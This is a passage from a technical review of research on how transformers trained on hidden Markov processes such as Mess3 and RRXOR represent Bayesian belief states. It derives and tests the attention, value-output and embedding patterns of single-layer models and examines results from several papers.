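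The critics have the better case against another claim, that the vectors for a set of categories form the corners of a simplex, because a few random vectors in a high-dimensional space almost always do too. A commenter who drew words at random from Gemma's vocabulary also found simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. The size of the simplex may therefore help distinguish these categories from random words, even though its shape does not.

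### Probe error over long training

The Mess3 fractal is a much more specific prediction than a right angle, but the 2024 experiment measured it after only a million training steps. If the network is approaching the exact beliefs, the probe error should keep falling with more training. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts tested this in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (June 2026), using the same process and nearly the same network. He trained 16 transformers from different random starts for 10 million steps each and measured the probe error throughout, on 1,024 sequences not used to fit the probe.

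After an early phase, the error fell roughly as a power law, with each tenfold increase in training dividing it by about the same factor. The 2024 error of 0.0004 was therefore one point on a falling curve. The prediction loss fell in a similar way, and the fractal became crisper.

He then trained one transformer for 100 million steps. Its probe error fell until about 30 million steps, then rose, and appeared to start levelling off.

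To explain this, Farrugia-Roberts proposed that the network was converging to a representation close to the Bayesian one but not identical to it. A transformer of finite size cannot compute the exact beliefs, so it may settle on the nearest arrangement that it can produce. Let $v_n$ be the activations for a fixed set of sequences after $n$ steps, $v^*$ the arrangement they approach, and $b$ the exact Bayesian one. Suppose the squared distance to $v^*$ shrinks as a power law, $An^{-E}$, and write $\delta = b - v^*$. The error that the probe measures is then

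$$\lVert v_n - b \rVert^2 = An^{-E} - 2\,(v_n - v^*)\cdot\delta + \lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

A one-dimensional example shows the resulting curve. The network starts at 10 and moves toward 0, and the Bayesian target is at 1. The network's squared error relative to the target starts at 81, falls to zero as the network passes 1, then rises and levels off at 1 as the network approaches 0. In many dimensions, the network need not pass exactly through the target, so the error can dip without reaching zero.

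Farrugia-Roberts derived this model at about 50 million steps, when he had already seen the upturn. It therefore explains the fall and the upturn in hindsight. It predicted only the levelling off, and only qualitatively. When he assumed a constant angle between $v_n - v^*$ and $\delta$ and fitted the remaining numbers, the model did not match the measured curve. The evidence for the upturn also comes from a single network.

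The error could rise because the network's beliefs became less Bayesian, or because long training pulled the vectors towards the bent version of the triangle that the final softmax requires. In the second case, a linear probe would fit the beliefs less well even though the network still held the same information. Fitting a second probe to the logarithms of the token probabilities at each stage of training would help to tell these explanations apart.

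## Deriving attention patterns, value-output vectors and embeddings

A probe can find the belief triangle at the end of a network without showing how the network computed it. Piotrowski and colleagues studied that computation in single-layer transformers. They started from the optimal update, simplified it to a form that one attention layer can compute, and derived what the attention pattern, value-output vectors and embeddings should then look like.

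Bayesian updating has to be simplified to fit a first attention layer because it computes each belief from the previous one, and a first layer has no earlier beliefs to use. The layer's value-output vectors depend only on the source token and its position, whereas in Bayesian updating a token's effect also depends on the tokens before it.

### One correction per past token

Piotrowski and colleagues replace the optimal belief with a sum. It starts from the stationary distribution $\pi$, and each past token adds a correction that ignores all the other tokens:

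$$\bar r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\pi T^{(z_s)}\,T^{d-s}}{\pi T^{(z_s)}\mathbf 1}-\pi\right)$$

Here $z_s$ is the token at position $s$, and $d$ is the current position. The fraction is the Bayesian belief of an observer who saw only the token $z_s$, $d-s$ steps ago. The factor $T^{d-s}$ accounts for the process's transitions since then. Subtracting $\pi$ leaves the change due to that token alone. The sum is the constrained belief.

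In Mess3 with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, a single 0 moves the observer's belief from the centre of the triangle to $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$, so the correction for a 0 just seen is $c_0 = (0.267, -0.133, -0.133)$. The matrix $T$ has 0.7 on its diagonal and 0.15 everywhere else. Multiplying $c_0$ by $T$ gives $(0.147, -0.073, -0.073)$, which is exactly $0.55\,c_0$, so one step later the correction points the same way but has 55 percent of its original length.

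The same happens to any vector whose entries add up to zero, so 0.55 is an eigenvalue of $T$. For Mess3 in general this eigenvalue is $\zeta = 1-3x$. It counts twice, because the vectors that add up to zero fill a plane. The only other eigenvalue is 1, which belongs to $\pi$. The constrained belief for Mess3 therefore simplifies to

$$\bar r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\zeta^{\,d-s}\,c_{z_s}.$$

Other HMMs can have several eigenvalues. If $T$ is diagonalizable, its powers split into $T^n = \sum_\lambda \lambda^n T_\lambda$, where the matrix $T_\lambda$ picks out the part of a vector that belongs to the eigenvalue $\lambda$. Each correction then splits into parts that shrink at their own rates:

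$$\bar r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\ \sum_{\lambda \neq 1}\lambda^{\,d-s}\,c_{z_s}T_\lambda$$

The distance between two tokens enters this formula only through powers of the eigenvalues. An attention pattern that depends on distance could supply those powers, and the value-output vectors could supply the rest of the formula.

The main text of the paper uses a shorter formula that replaces the fraction with $\pi T^{|z_s}T^{d-s}$, where $T^{|z}$ is $T^{(z)}$ with each row rescaled to sum to one. The two formulas give different results for Mess3, although the appendix treats them as equal. After a single 0, the shorter one gives $(0.522, 0.239, 0.239)$ instead of $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$. It weights the three possible starting states equally, although a process that starts in the first state is more likely to emit a 0. Because Mess3 is symmetric, the resulting correction still points in the right direction,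 but it has only 71 percent of the correct length. The difference does not affect predictions about directions and ratios, but it does affect any comparison with the true beliefs. For a long run of 0s, the shorter formula gives a belief of 0.754 in the first state and the full formula gives 0.926, while the Bayesian value is 0.818.

### How close the sum comes to Bayes

After two 0s, the constrained belief in the first state is $1/3 + 0.267 \times 1.55 = 0.747$, close to the Bayesian 0.735. The gap widens with each further 0 because the formula counts overlapping evidence more than once. Each new 0 adds the same 0.267 to the sum, whereas a Bayesian observer treats a 0 as weaker evidence when it was already likely.

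The error is smallest when tokens carry little information about the state. At $\alpha = 1/3$ they carry none, and near that value the constrained belief differs from the Bayesian belief only by terms of order $(\alpha - 1/3)^2$. At $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$, the values in the 2024 experiment, the formula does not always give valid probabilities. After two 0 tokens, it gives $(1.289, -0.145, -0.145)$, which lies outside the triangle.

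The constrained belief matches the Bayesian belief less well when tokens conflict. *Towards understanding the representation of belief state*, a blog post that works through Mess3 at these values, gives the Bayesian belief after the sequence 2, 2, 2, 1 as about $(0.04, 0.40, 0.57)$, so the final 1 has nearly cancelled the effect of the three 2s. The constrained belief for the same sequence is $(-0.49, 0.29, 1.20)$, which still strongly favors the third state.

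A sum of contributions from separate positions can approximate the Bayesian belief better than the constrained belief does, if its weights are chosen as in multiple regression to allow for the overlap between tokens. Simplex (2025), the research group behind much of this work, describes the constrained belief as what one would believe if one could only sum such contributions, which wrongly suggests that it is the best such sum. For pasts of two tokens at $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, the regression weights halve the mean squared error relative to the Bayesian belief, from 0.0020 to 0.0010. For long pasts, the best weights shrink by a factor of about 0.47 per step, compared with 0.55 for the constrained belief.

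The two sums differ far more at $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$, where the constrained belief implies a factor of 0.85 per step and the regression about 0.49. Those values would make a good test of which sum a network computes. Optimal prediction alone does not determine which sum it computes, because the training loss depends only on the output, and the MLP can correct part of the error before the output.

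### Adding logarithms instead

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) expresses Bayes' rule as a sum by taking logarithms. The log probability of a hypothesis after $t$ observations is its initial log probability, plus one log-likelihood term per observation, minus a normalizing constant. Each log-likelihood term is the log probability of a token given the hypothesis and all the earlier tokens. A first-layer value-output vector cannot depend on the earlier tokens, so it cannot in general represent one of these terms.

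The dependence disappears when the hidden cause stays fixed and the tokens are independent given that cause. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, trained two-layer transformers on such a task, in which a binary cause produces two effects that each match it with probability $p$. Each effect shifts the log-odds of the cause up or down by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $p = 0.8$, one effect gives odds of 4 to 1, and two that agree give 16 to 1. They found a direction in the residual stream after attention that tracks the combined evidence, and the final layer normalization turns it into an approximate posterior.

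In Mess3 the hidden state can change with each token. Accounting for that possible change is linear in the probabilities but not in their logarithms, while the evidence from a token is additive only in the logarithms. No choice of coordinates makes the whole update a sum, so a sum of separate contributions can only approximate the belief.

The logarithmic version is still worth comparing. Suppose each token adds $\zeta^{\,d-s}\log(\alpha/\beta)$ to the score of the state it indicates, and a softmax then turns the three scores into probabilities. At $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, the belief in the first state comes out as follows:

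| Past tokens | Full Bayes | Constrained belief | Decaying log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0, 0 | 0.735 | 0.747 | 0.733 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.788 | 0.827 | 0.793 |
| 0, 1 | 0.316 | 0.347 | 0.314 |
| long run of 0s | 0.818 | 0.926 | 0.852 |

Adding logarithms is more accurate in every row where the methods differ, but it also fails when strong evidence conflicts. At $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$, it gives the third state a probability of 0.94 after the sequence 2, 2, 2, 1, while the Bayesian probability is 0.57.

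Before the softmax, however, the two sums have the same shape. The correction $c_0$ equals $(\alpha-\beta)$ times the vector $(2/3, -1/3, -1/3)$. The log evidence from a 0, shifted so that its entries sum to zero, equals $\log(\alpha/\beta)$ times the same vector. Both contributions shrink by a factor of $\zeta$ per step, so the clouds of points they predict differ only in size, which a linear map can correct.

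Piotrowski and colleagues interpret attention as adding vectors within the belief simplex. For Mess3, even a perfect match between their predicted shape and the residual stream after attention would fit equally well with the logarithmic reading, in which attention adds up evidence on a log scale. Points outside the triangle are unsurprising on that reading, because evidence has no upper limit and the MLP and softmax have yet to convert it into probabilities.

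### From the sum to the parts of the head

To connect the formula to the network, Piotrowski and colleagues assume that some linear map $f$ carries the residual stream just after attention onto the constrained belief, measured from the centre of the triangle. That stream is the embedding $x_d$ plus the head's update, so the assumption reads

$$f(x_d) + \sum_{s \le d} A_{d,s}\,f(v_s) = \sum_{s \le d}\zeta^{\,d-s}\,c_{z_s}.$$

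They adopted this assumption partly because they had already seen attention in their trained models fall by roughly $\zeta$ per step; they did not derive it from the training objective. They therefore did not predict the decay before observing it, although the formula for its rate has no adjustable parameters.

The next step is to match the two sides source by source. If the attention weights depend only on position, changing one past token changes a single term on each side, so those terms must agree (apart from constants that don't depend on the tokens). For an earlier source, $s < d$, this gives

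$$A_{d,s}\,f(v_s) = \zeta^{\,d-s}\,c_{z_s}.$$

The current token also contributes through its own embedding, so for that token

$$f(x_d) + A_{d,d}\,f(v_d) = c_{z_d}.$$

**Attention.** The value-output vector $v_s$ is the same for every destination. When the destination moves one position further away, the right-hand side of the first equation shrinks by $\zeta$, and only the attention weight can shrink to match. Hence

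$$A_{d+1,s} = \zeta\,A_{d,s} \qquad \text{for } d > s.$$

With $\zeta = 0.55$, if the second position attends to the first with weight 0.4, the third must attend to it with weight 0.22 and the fourth with weight 0.121. The rule relates the weights that different destinations give to the same source, but it does not require the weights at a single destination to fall off exponentially.

For a sequence of ten tokens, the attention pattern has 55 weights, of which 45 are free because each row must add up to one. The rule reduces these 45 to nine, one for each source except the last.

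**Value-output vectors.** Setting $d = s+1$ in the equation for earlier sources gives

$$f(v_s) = \frac{\zeta}{A_{s+1,s}}\,c_{z_s}.$$

All value-output vectors for the token 0 should therefore be parallel, wherever the 0 occurs, and the same holds for 1 and 2. The three directions point to the three corners of the triangle. The length of each vector is inversely proportional to the attention its position receives from the next position, because a vector weighted by less attention must be longer to make the same contribution.

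**Embeddings.** Substituting this result into the equation for the current token gives

$$f(x_s) = \left(1-\frac{\zeta A_{s,s}}{A_{s+1,s}}\right)c_{z_s}.$$

The embeddings should thus be parallel to the value-output vectors. They supply whatever part of the current token's correction the head does not. If $\zeta$ times the weight a position gives itself equals the weight it receives from the next position, the head supplies the entire correction and the embedding maps to zero.

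These predictions cover only the part of each vector that $f$ retains, which is two of its 64 dimensions. An embedding can carry other information, such as position, in the remaining directions.

### An attention pattern that satisfies all the equations

For $\zeta = 0.55$, there is exactly one attention pattern for which every embedding maps to zero. Its first four rows are:

| Destination | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
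|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | | |
| 3 | 0.303 | 0.248 | 0.45 | |
| 4 | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.248 | 0.45 |

Each row sums to one, apart from rounding. Each weight below the diagonal is 0.55 times the weight above it, unless the weight above is on the diagonal. For source 1, the ratio also happens to hold from the diagonal weight, which is 1.

The first position is special because it can attend only to itself. It receives an attention weight of 0.55 from the next position, while every later source receives 0.248 from the position after it. A 0 at the first position therefore has value-output vector $c_0$, and a later 0 has $c_0/0.45$, or about $2.22\,c_0$. For the sequence 0, 0 the head adds $0.55\,c_0 + 0.45 \times 2.22\,c_0 = 1.55\,c_0$, which gives the 0.747 found above. Piotrowski and colleagues likewise report an unusually large weight $A_{2,1}$, shorter value-output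 vectors at the first position, and embeddings near the origin.

The vectors' greater length also allows a weighted average to produce a growing sum. Adding $2.22\,c_0$ to the centre of the belief triangle gives the point $(0.926, 0.037, 0.037)$, which is the limit for a long run of 0s. The head takes a weighted average of three such points. At $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$, the three points lie far outside the triangle, with a largest coordinate of 3.78.

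However, the equations allow some solutions that the architecture does not. The embedding is a token vector plus a position vector, so replacing a 0 with a 1 changes it by the same amount at every position. The factor in front of $c_{z_s}$ in the embedding formula must therefore be the same at every position. Similarly, the lengths of the value-output vectors can vary with position only if layer normalization rescales the embeddings before the head multiplies them. Without this rescaling, no attention pattern based on position alone satisfies all the equations. Equal lengths and equal embedding factors would require every position to attend to itself with the same weight. That weight is 1 at the first position, so it would have to be 1 everywhere, and the head would move no information between positions.

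This restriction may explain why Piotrowski and colleagues' formula gives the wrong sign for the embeddings at the first two positions, a mismatch they did not resolve. A model that adds token and position vectors cannot reverse the token's contribution at only those two positions.

### Why a negative eigenvalue requires two heads

When $x$ is greater than $1/3$, the eigenvalue $\zeta = 1-3x$ is negative. At $x = 0.5$, the largest value allowed, the process leaves its current state at every step, and $\zeta = -0.5$. Observing a 0 then makes the first state more likely at that step but less likely one step later. The correction from that 0 starts at $c_0$ and becomes $-0.5\,c_0$, $0.25\,c_0$ and $-0.125\,c_0$ over the next three steps.

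A single head cannot reproduce this alternation. The attention rule would require $A_{3,1} = -0.5\,A_{2,1}$, but softmax never produces a negative weight. The value-output vector can't change sign either, because it is the same for every destination.

Two heads can do it if their value-output vectors point in opposite directions. In the solution that Piotrowski and colleagues propose, one head handles even distances and the other odd distances:

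$$A^{(1)}_{d,s}f\big(v^{(1)}_s\big) = |\zeta|^{d-s}c_{z_s} \ \ (d-s \text{ even}), \qquad A^{(2)}_{d,s}f\big(v^{(2)}_s\big) = -|\zeta|^{d-s}c_{z_s} \ \ (d-s \text{ odd})$$

Each head gives no attention to the distances assigned to the other. Within a head, attention to a fixed source is multiplied by $\zeta^2$ every two positions, which is 0.25 at $x = 0.5$. The constrained belief determines only the heads' combined contribution, so other ways of dividing it between them also work. For example, if both heads add the same amount at some distance, in opposite directions, the additions cancel. Piotrowski and colleagues say that the correspondence with individual heads no longer holds when the first layer has many heads.

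The need for a second head should also grow gradually as $x$ rises above $1/3$. At $x = 1/3$, every next state is equally likely, so only the latest token matters and the head has no past evidence to bring forward. Just above that value, a single head can still handle the two most recent tokens. The embedding can supply the positive correction for the latest token, while the head uses reversed value-output vectors to supply the negative correction for the token before it. The conflict begins with the token two steps back, whose correction is $\zeta^2$ times the size of the latest token's. This factor is 0.0025 at $x = 0.35$ but 0.25 at $x = 0.5$, where Piotrowski and colleagues show a one-head model failing to form the right geometry.

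In an online post, Simplex preregistered further predictions for data that combine two independent Mess3 processes. If both processes have an eigenvalue of 0.7, one attention head should be enough. Eigenvalues of 0.7 and 0.3 should take two heads, because the evidence decays at two rates. Eigenvalues of 0.7 and −0.3 should take three heads, while 0.7 and −0.7 should take only two, because even and odd distances can then share the same decay rate.

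Two of these predictions have problems. The first is that Mess3 cannot have an eigenvalue of −0.7, because $x$ cannot exceed 0.5, although 0.5 and −0.5 would test the same idea. The second is that two heads are in principle enough for 0.7 and −0.3. At distance $n$, one head can have attention proportional to $0.7^n + (-0.3)^n$ and the other to $0.7^n - (-0.3)^n$, both positive for all $n \geq 1$. If the first head adds the two processes' corrections and the second subtracts one from the other, their combined update gives each process the correct decay. A two-head model that learned this case would therefore be evidence against the proposed division of labour, but not against the spectral formula.

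### Evidence that single tokens do not carry

The constrained belief keeps the information in each token alone but discards any that comes only from combinations of tokens. The loss is modest for Mess3 but almost total for the Random-Random-XOR process, where every third token depends on the two before it.

Suppose an observer sees a single 0 without knowing its place in the cycle. The 0 may have been the first random bit, so the state that follows a first bit of 0 becomes more likely, and the state that follows a first bit of 1 becomes less likely by the same amount. After one more random bit, both states lead to the two possible XOR outcomes with equal probability, so the correction vanishes after one step.

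*Constrained belief updates and geometric structures*, a report from a 2025 research hackathon, also concludes from the formula that earlier tokens should contribute nothing. Yet the four-layer transformer trained for that project reached 89 percent of optimal performance, measured as the ratio of the lowest possible loss to the actual loss. The transformer must therefore combine information from different positions in a way the formula omits. It could do this through attention weights that depend on the tokens, or through later layers, whose value-output vectors already contain information from several positions.

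The additive limit thus applies to a single attention layer with position-based weights, not to transformers in general. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that the uncertainty of a transformer with 2.68 million parameters matched the exact Bayesian value to within 0.000075 bits on average, on HMM sequences of up to 20 tokens. Dai and colleagues describe a construction that combines belief updates in a binary tree, so the number of layers grows only logarithmically with sequence length.

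## How well the derived attention circuit matches trained models

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer transformer for each pair of α and x values they tested. Each model used vectors of 64 numbers and one or two attention heads, and was trained on about 15 million tokens, roughly a fortieth as many as the 2024 Mess3 network. Their sequences had no start marker, an extra token that many models place before the input and that a head can attend to when little in the earlier tokens is relevant.

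The researchers ran every sequence of up to ten tokens through each model and used PCA to choose the plane to plot. PCA does not use the predicted beliefs, so a fractal in that plane cannot be an artifact of fitting a flexible probe to them. In some cases they rotated the PCA axes slightly to line up with the theory, which changes only the angle from which a shape is viewed. Most of their comparisons are side-by-side plots of predicted and measured values, with no numerical measure of error.

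### What the researchers saw first

The exponential decay of attention is weak evidence for the theory because it inspired the theory. In 2024, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues reported in *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that the fractals after attention differed from the belief-state geometry. They then described the process that forms these fractals and connected that process to constrained belief updating. The 2025 paper also presents the observed decay before the assumption that attention computes the constrained belief.

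That assumption also led to predictions that the decay alone does not imply, such as the lengths of the value-output vectors and the need for a second head. The paper does not give dates for the individual measurements, so the researchers may have noticed some of these patterns before deriving them.

### Attention weights

The most detailed comparison uses $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, where $\zeta = 0.55$. The attention weights hardly depended on which tokens a sequence contained, as the derivation assumes, and were close to the predicted values.

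The derived rule, $A_{d+1,s} = \zeta A_{d,s}$, predicts more than exponential decay. If attention only fell by a factor of 0.55 per step back, with each row rescaled to sum to one, the weight on the previous token would decline gradually, from 0.35 at the second position to 0.30, 0.27 and 0.26 at the next three. In the derived pattern whose embeddings map to zero, that weight is 0.55 at the second position and 0.25 at every later one. The measured weights fit the derived pattern better than plain exponential decay, because the value at the second position is unusually large and the rest are close together.

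### Value-output vectors and embeddings

The value-output vectors formed three clusters, one per token, at the corners of a triangle. All vectors for the same token were parallel, as predicted. The embeddings lay near the centre of the triangle and were parallel to the value-output vectors.

The directions are a weak test, however, because the symmetry of Mess3 nearly guarantees them. If a network treats the three tokens alike, anything it stores about a 0 in the plane of the triangle must point towards the 0 corner or directly away from it. A network that used different weights for past evidence would show the same three directions. A process without this symmetry would test the predicted directions properly.

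The lengths are more informative, and they matched the predicted inverse relation to attention. The vectors at the first position were shorter than the rest, which clustered at a common length. But the prediction uses the measured attention weights, so this comparison tests a relation between two parts of the head and does not determine either part on its own.

The predictions fail most clearly for the embeddings at the first two positions, where the formula gives the wrong sign, so the predicted vectors point in the opposite direction to the measured ones. From the third position onwards, the predicted embeddings match the measured ones.

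The wrong sign may reflect only a small error. At the first position, the formula multiplies the token's correction by $1 - \zeta/A_{2,1}$. With $\zeta = 0.55$, this factor is $-0.10$ if $A_{2,1}$ is 0.50 and $+0.08$ if $A_{2,1}$ is 0.60. A modest departure from the ideal attention pattern can therefore reverse a vector that is already close to zero. By the same reasoning, the correct signs at later positions are only modest evidence for the formula.

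### The fractal after attention

The theory predicts the complete shape of the activations in the residual stream between attention and the MLP, which is the set of constrained beliefs for all sequences. This shape often looks quite different from the Bayesian fractal, so a match is informative. Piotrowski and colleagues report a close match for α between about 0.2 and 0.6. The deviations grow gradually outside that range, but the overall structure stays similar. Simplex also says the theory works well at this stage, "though not perfectly", and that it has some leads on the deviations.

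Over most of that range, the constrained belief is hardest to distinguish from its natural alternative, the regression sum that comes closest to the Bayesian belief. At $x = 0.15$, the constrained belief always discounts old evidence by a factor of 0.55 per step. For long pasts, the regression sum uses a factor of 0.53 at $\alpha = 0.2$, 0.47 at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 0.25 at $\alpha = 0.85$. The two sums are almost the same at the low end of the range and very different above it.

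At $\alpha = 0.6$ the difference should be visible by eye, because a factor above one half makes the three smaller copies inside the fractal overlap and a factor below one half leaves gaps between them. The close match at this value therefore favours the constrained belief. The growing deviations at higher $\alpha$ could mean that the network moves towards the more accurate sum, or that its attention starts to depend on the tokens. Measuring decay rates at $\alpha = 0.85$ would help distinguish these explanations.

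Dai and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head transformer of the same width on another three-state HMM and offered a third interpretation, that the model is a linear predictor over a window of recent tokens.

### More than two dimensions

The predicted triangle is flat, so two principal components could hold all the variance if the stream contained nothing else. Piotrowski and colleagues report the explained variance for four settings:

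| $x$ | α | After attention: share in two components | After attention: components needed for 95% | After MLP: share in two components | After MLP: components needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 88% | 3 | 98% | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 89% | 3 | 77% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 85% | 4 | 86% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 80% | 5 | 71% | 6 |

After attention, the first two components account for most of the variance in every setting. At $\alpha = 0.6$ their shares are also nearly equal, as they would be for a symmetric triangle. The shares are 46 and 42 percent for $x = 0.15$, and 41 and 40 percent for $x = 0.5$.

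In the setting where a single component is enough after the MLP, one direction holds 96 percent of the variance. This is odd, because an undistorted triangle would spread its variance equally over two directions. Either the network has greatly stretched the triangle, or most of the variance in its final stream is unrelated to the triangle.

Extra dimensions do not contradict the derivation, but they mean the theory leaves much of the stream unexplained, especially at $x = 0.5$. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that the alternating corrections in this regime may produce the extra dimensions. For example, two heads could write to different planes, which together span up to four dimensions.

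### The fractal after the MLP

In the plots, PCA projections of the final stream closely match the Bayesian fractal. This match is only weak evidence about the attention circuit, because any network that predicts Mess3 well must end up with nearly this shape. The match may also be temporary, because in the much longer run in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, the error relative to the exact beliefs eventually rose again.

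The theory gives the shapes before and after the MLP but not the map between them. Piotrowski and colleagues describe this map as a continuous warping that stretches some regions and compresses others but preserves the topology. They leave its mathematical properties to future work.

A worked case shows that the map cannot be quite so simple. Take $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$ again, and compare two sequences that mirror each other:

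| Past tokens | Constrained belief | Bayesian belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | (0.464, 0.472, 0.064) | (0.441, 0.412, 0.147) |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | (0.472, 0.464, 0.064) | (0.412, 0.441, 0.147) |

After 1, 1, 1, 0, the constrained belief slightly favours the second state, but the Bayesian belief favours the first. To turn the constrained belief into the Bayesian one, the MLP has to move it across the line where the first two states are equally likely. A warping of the plane that treats 0 and 1 alike and never folds cannot do this, because it keeps every point on its own side of that line.

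The network can distinguish the two pasts by using another dimension of the stream, such as one that records the latest token. Or it can get such cases slightly wrong, which would matter little because the beliefs involved are so close. Removing the information about the latest token from the other dimensions, while leaving the plane untouched, would show whether the MLP relies on it.

### One head or two

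The two-head experiment is the strongest test of the theory because it changes the architecture and checks for a specific failure. At $x = 0.5$, the correction from a past token switches sign at every step, and a single head cannot reproduce this alternation.

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a one-head model and a two-head model at this setting. The one-head model formed an incomplete version of the belief geometry and predicted worse than the two-head model, whose geometry closely matched the correct one. Across the settings they tried, a single layer with two heads was enough to bring the model's predictions close to the optimal probabilities.

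The two heads at $x = 0.5$ split the computation as predicted. Their value-output vectors for the same token pointed in opposite directions. When the researchers multiplied each head's average attention by the length of its value-output vectors and subtracted one result from the other, the difference alternated in sign and shrank with distance as $\zeta^n$ does. These results, and the fact that one head was enough at $x = 0.15$, suggest that the second head did more than make the model more flexible.

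This is good evidence that the first layer adds up separate, position-weighted contributions from past tokens. It is weaker evidence that the sum is the constrained belief, because the regression sum also alternates at $x = 0.5$ and would need a second head for the same reason. At $\alpha = 0.6$, its factor is about $-0.42$ per step instead of $-0.5$.

### Additive evidence in another task

Mohammadpour and Franke found a similar sum in transformers trained to infer a hidden cause from its effects. The cause never changes within a sequence, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1, so old evidence should keep its full weight. In all 45 of their trained models, the stream after attention was almost exactly a sum of two token terms of nearly equal length.

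The belief at this stage took only three values, although the exact belief took five. It indicated whether the evidence favoured one value of the cause, favoured the other or was balanced, but not how many effects supported the favoured value. A weighted average would produce this result, because the average of two equal vectors is the same vector. The derived Mess3 circuit avoids the problem by using longer value-output vectors at later positions.

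### Attention that depends on content

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (December 2025) examines larger transformers on tasks where attention by position alone is not enough. In its main task, each sequence comes from a new random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The model receives some of the pairs and predicts the output for a new input. Since no output occurs twice, the correct prediction assigns equal probability to every output that has not yet appeared.

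Its HMM task also uses a new process for every sequence, with five hidden states and five tokens. Each sequence starts with a ten-token header that encodes the transition and emission probabilities, followed by the observations. These models have to read the rules from the header and apply them, whereas the Mess3 models could store one fixed process's matrices in their weights. The paper also includes tasks on linear regression and recalling stored pairs.

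The paper gives two accounts of what its HMM models learn to predict. In the theoretical section, they predict the next observation. In the description of the experiment, they are trained at each position to predict the belief state, meaning the probabilities of the hidden states given the observations so far.

If the second account is right, the task tests whether a transformer can carry out Bayesian updating for an HMM it has never seen. That is a demanding test, but it does not show whether next-token training leads a network to form beliefs about hidden states, because the training target supplies those beliefs and the softmax at the output forces the final layer to encode their logarithms linearly.

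The transformer's average entropy error was tiny at the training length of 20 observations and rose only to 0.0125 bits at 30 observations and 0.029 bits at 50. An MLP of the same size, given all the tokens at once, was off by about 0.4 bits at every length. Switching off attention in the transformer's top two layers raised its error at 50 observations to 1.79 bits.

Two of the paper's accuracy figures for the HMM task are inconsistent, though. The paper reports an average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact answer of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. For a divergence that small, Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound, limits the distance to about 0.007, or 0.015 under a looser definition of distance. At least one figure must be wrong, unless they come from different runs.

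The paper makes claims about the geometry of keys, attention and values. The first is that keys in the first layer are nearly perpendicular, which gives each token its own address for attention to look up. The average absolute cosine between keys was 0.052 in the matching model and 0.061 in the HMM model, compared with the paper's reported random baselines of 0.082 and 0.079.

Those baselines look too high. For independent random directions, the average absolute cosine is about 0.058 in the matching model's 192 dimensions and 0.050 in the HMM model's 256. The matching model's keys are only slightly closer to perpendicular than random directions would be, and the HMM model's keys are less close. The stated baselines may come from keys in an untrained layer, which overlap more than independent random vectors do. If so, training did spread the keys out, but the near-right angles still need no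 special explanation.

In the matching model, queries in the first layer were similar to many keys, while queries in a deep layer were similar mainly to the keys of hypotheses not yet ruled out. The Mess3 circuit has no such selection by content, and its attention weights depend almost entirely on distance. The two findings are compatible because the Mess3 task doesn't require looking anything up.

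The claim about values rests on a PCA plot of attention outputs, again from the matching model. After 100,000 training steps, the outputs for cases with little remaining uncertainty were clustered together. By 150,000 steps, they lay along a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the correct answer. The attention patterns barely changed over those 50,000 steps, so the researchers concluded that the network first learns where to route information and then learns to represent uncertainty more precisely.

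A simpler possible explanation is that the curve follows position, which a transformer receives as part of its input. As the paper specifies the task, inputs never repeat, so the entropy at the $k$th pair is always $\log_2(21-k)$, and ordering by entropy also orders by position. Some of the paper's other results include repeated inputs, for which the entropy drops to nearly zero at any position. Plotting those cases on the same axes would show whether the curve follows entropy or position.

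## Where across the layers the predicted structure appears

For a one-layer transformer, the constrained-belief derivation predicts one fractal after attention and another after the MLP. For deeper networks, the argument from optimal prediction doesn't specify where the structure should appear. It shows that a good predictor must distinguish pasts with different futures, but the network could represent that distinction in any layer, or partly in several. The argument directly constrains only the final layer, whose vector must yield the right next-token probabilities.

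For Mess3 this is enough to locate the belief, because the next-token probabilities determine it. Shai and colleagues also trained a transformer on the Random-Random-XOR process (RRXOR), for which the next-token probabilities do not determine the belief.

### Beliefs that share a prediction

RRXOR repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR, which is 1 only if the bits differ. It has five hidden states, with one at the start of each triple, two after the first bit (one for 0 and one for 1), and two after the second bit, when the next token is certain (0 in one state and 1 in the other).

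An observer who sees 0, 0, 1, 0 can already work out where the sequence is in the cycle. If the first three tokens were a complete triple, the third would have to be 0, not 1. If the first token ended a triple, the next three would have to be 0, 1, 1, not 0, 1, 0. So the second token must have ended a triple, the 1 and 0 after it are random bits, and the next token must be 1.

Suppose that 1 arrives, followed by one more token. This token is the first bit of a new triple, and whether it is 0 or 1, the second bit is a fair coin flip. The two possible pasts differ only in what they imply about the third bit. If the second bit is 0, the third must equal the first.

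For any belief, the probability that the next token is 0 is

$$P(0) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left(\eta_{\text{forced 0}} - \eta_{\text{forced 1}}\right),$$

where each $\eta$ is the observer's probability for that state. The belief has four free coordinates, but the prediction depends on a single combination of them. The 36 belief states give only 11 different next-token predictions, and ten of them predict a fair coin flip.

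### What the final layer can lose

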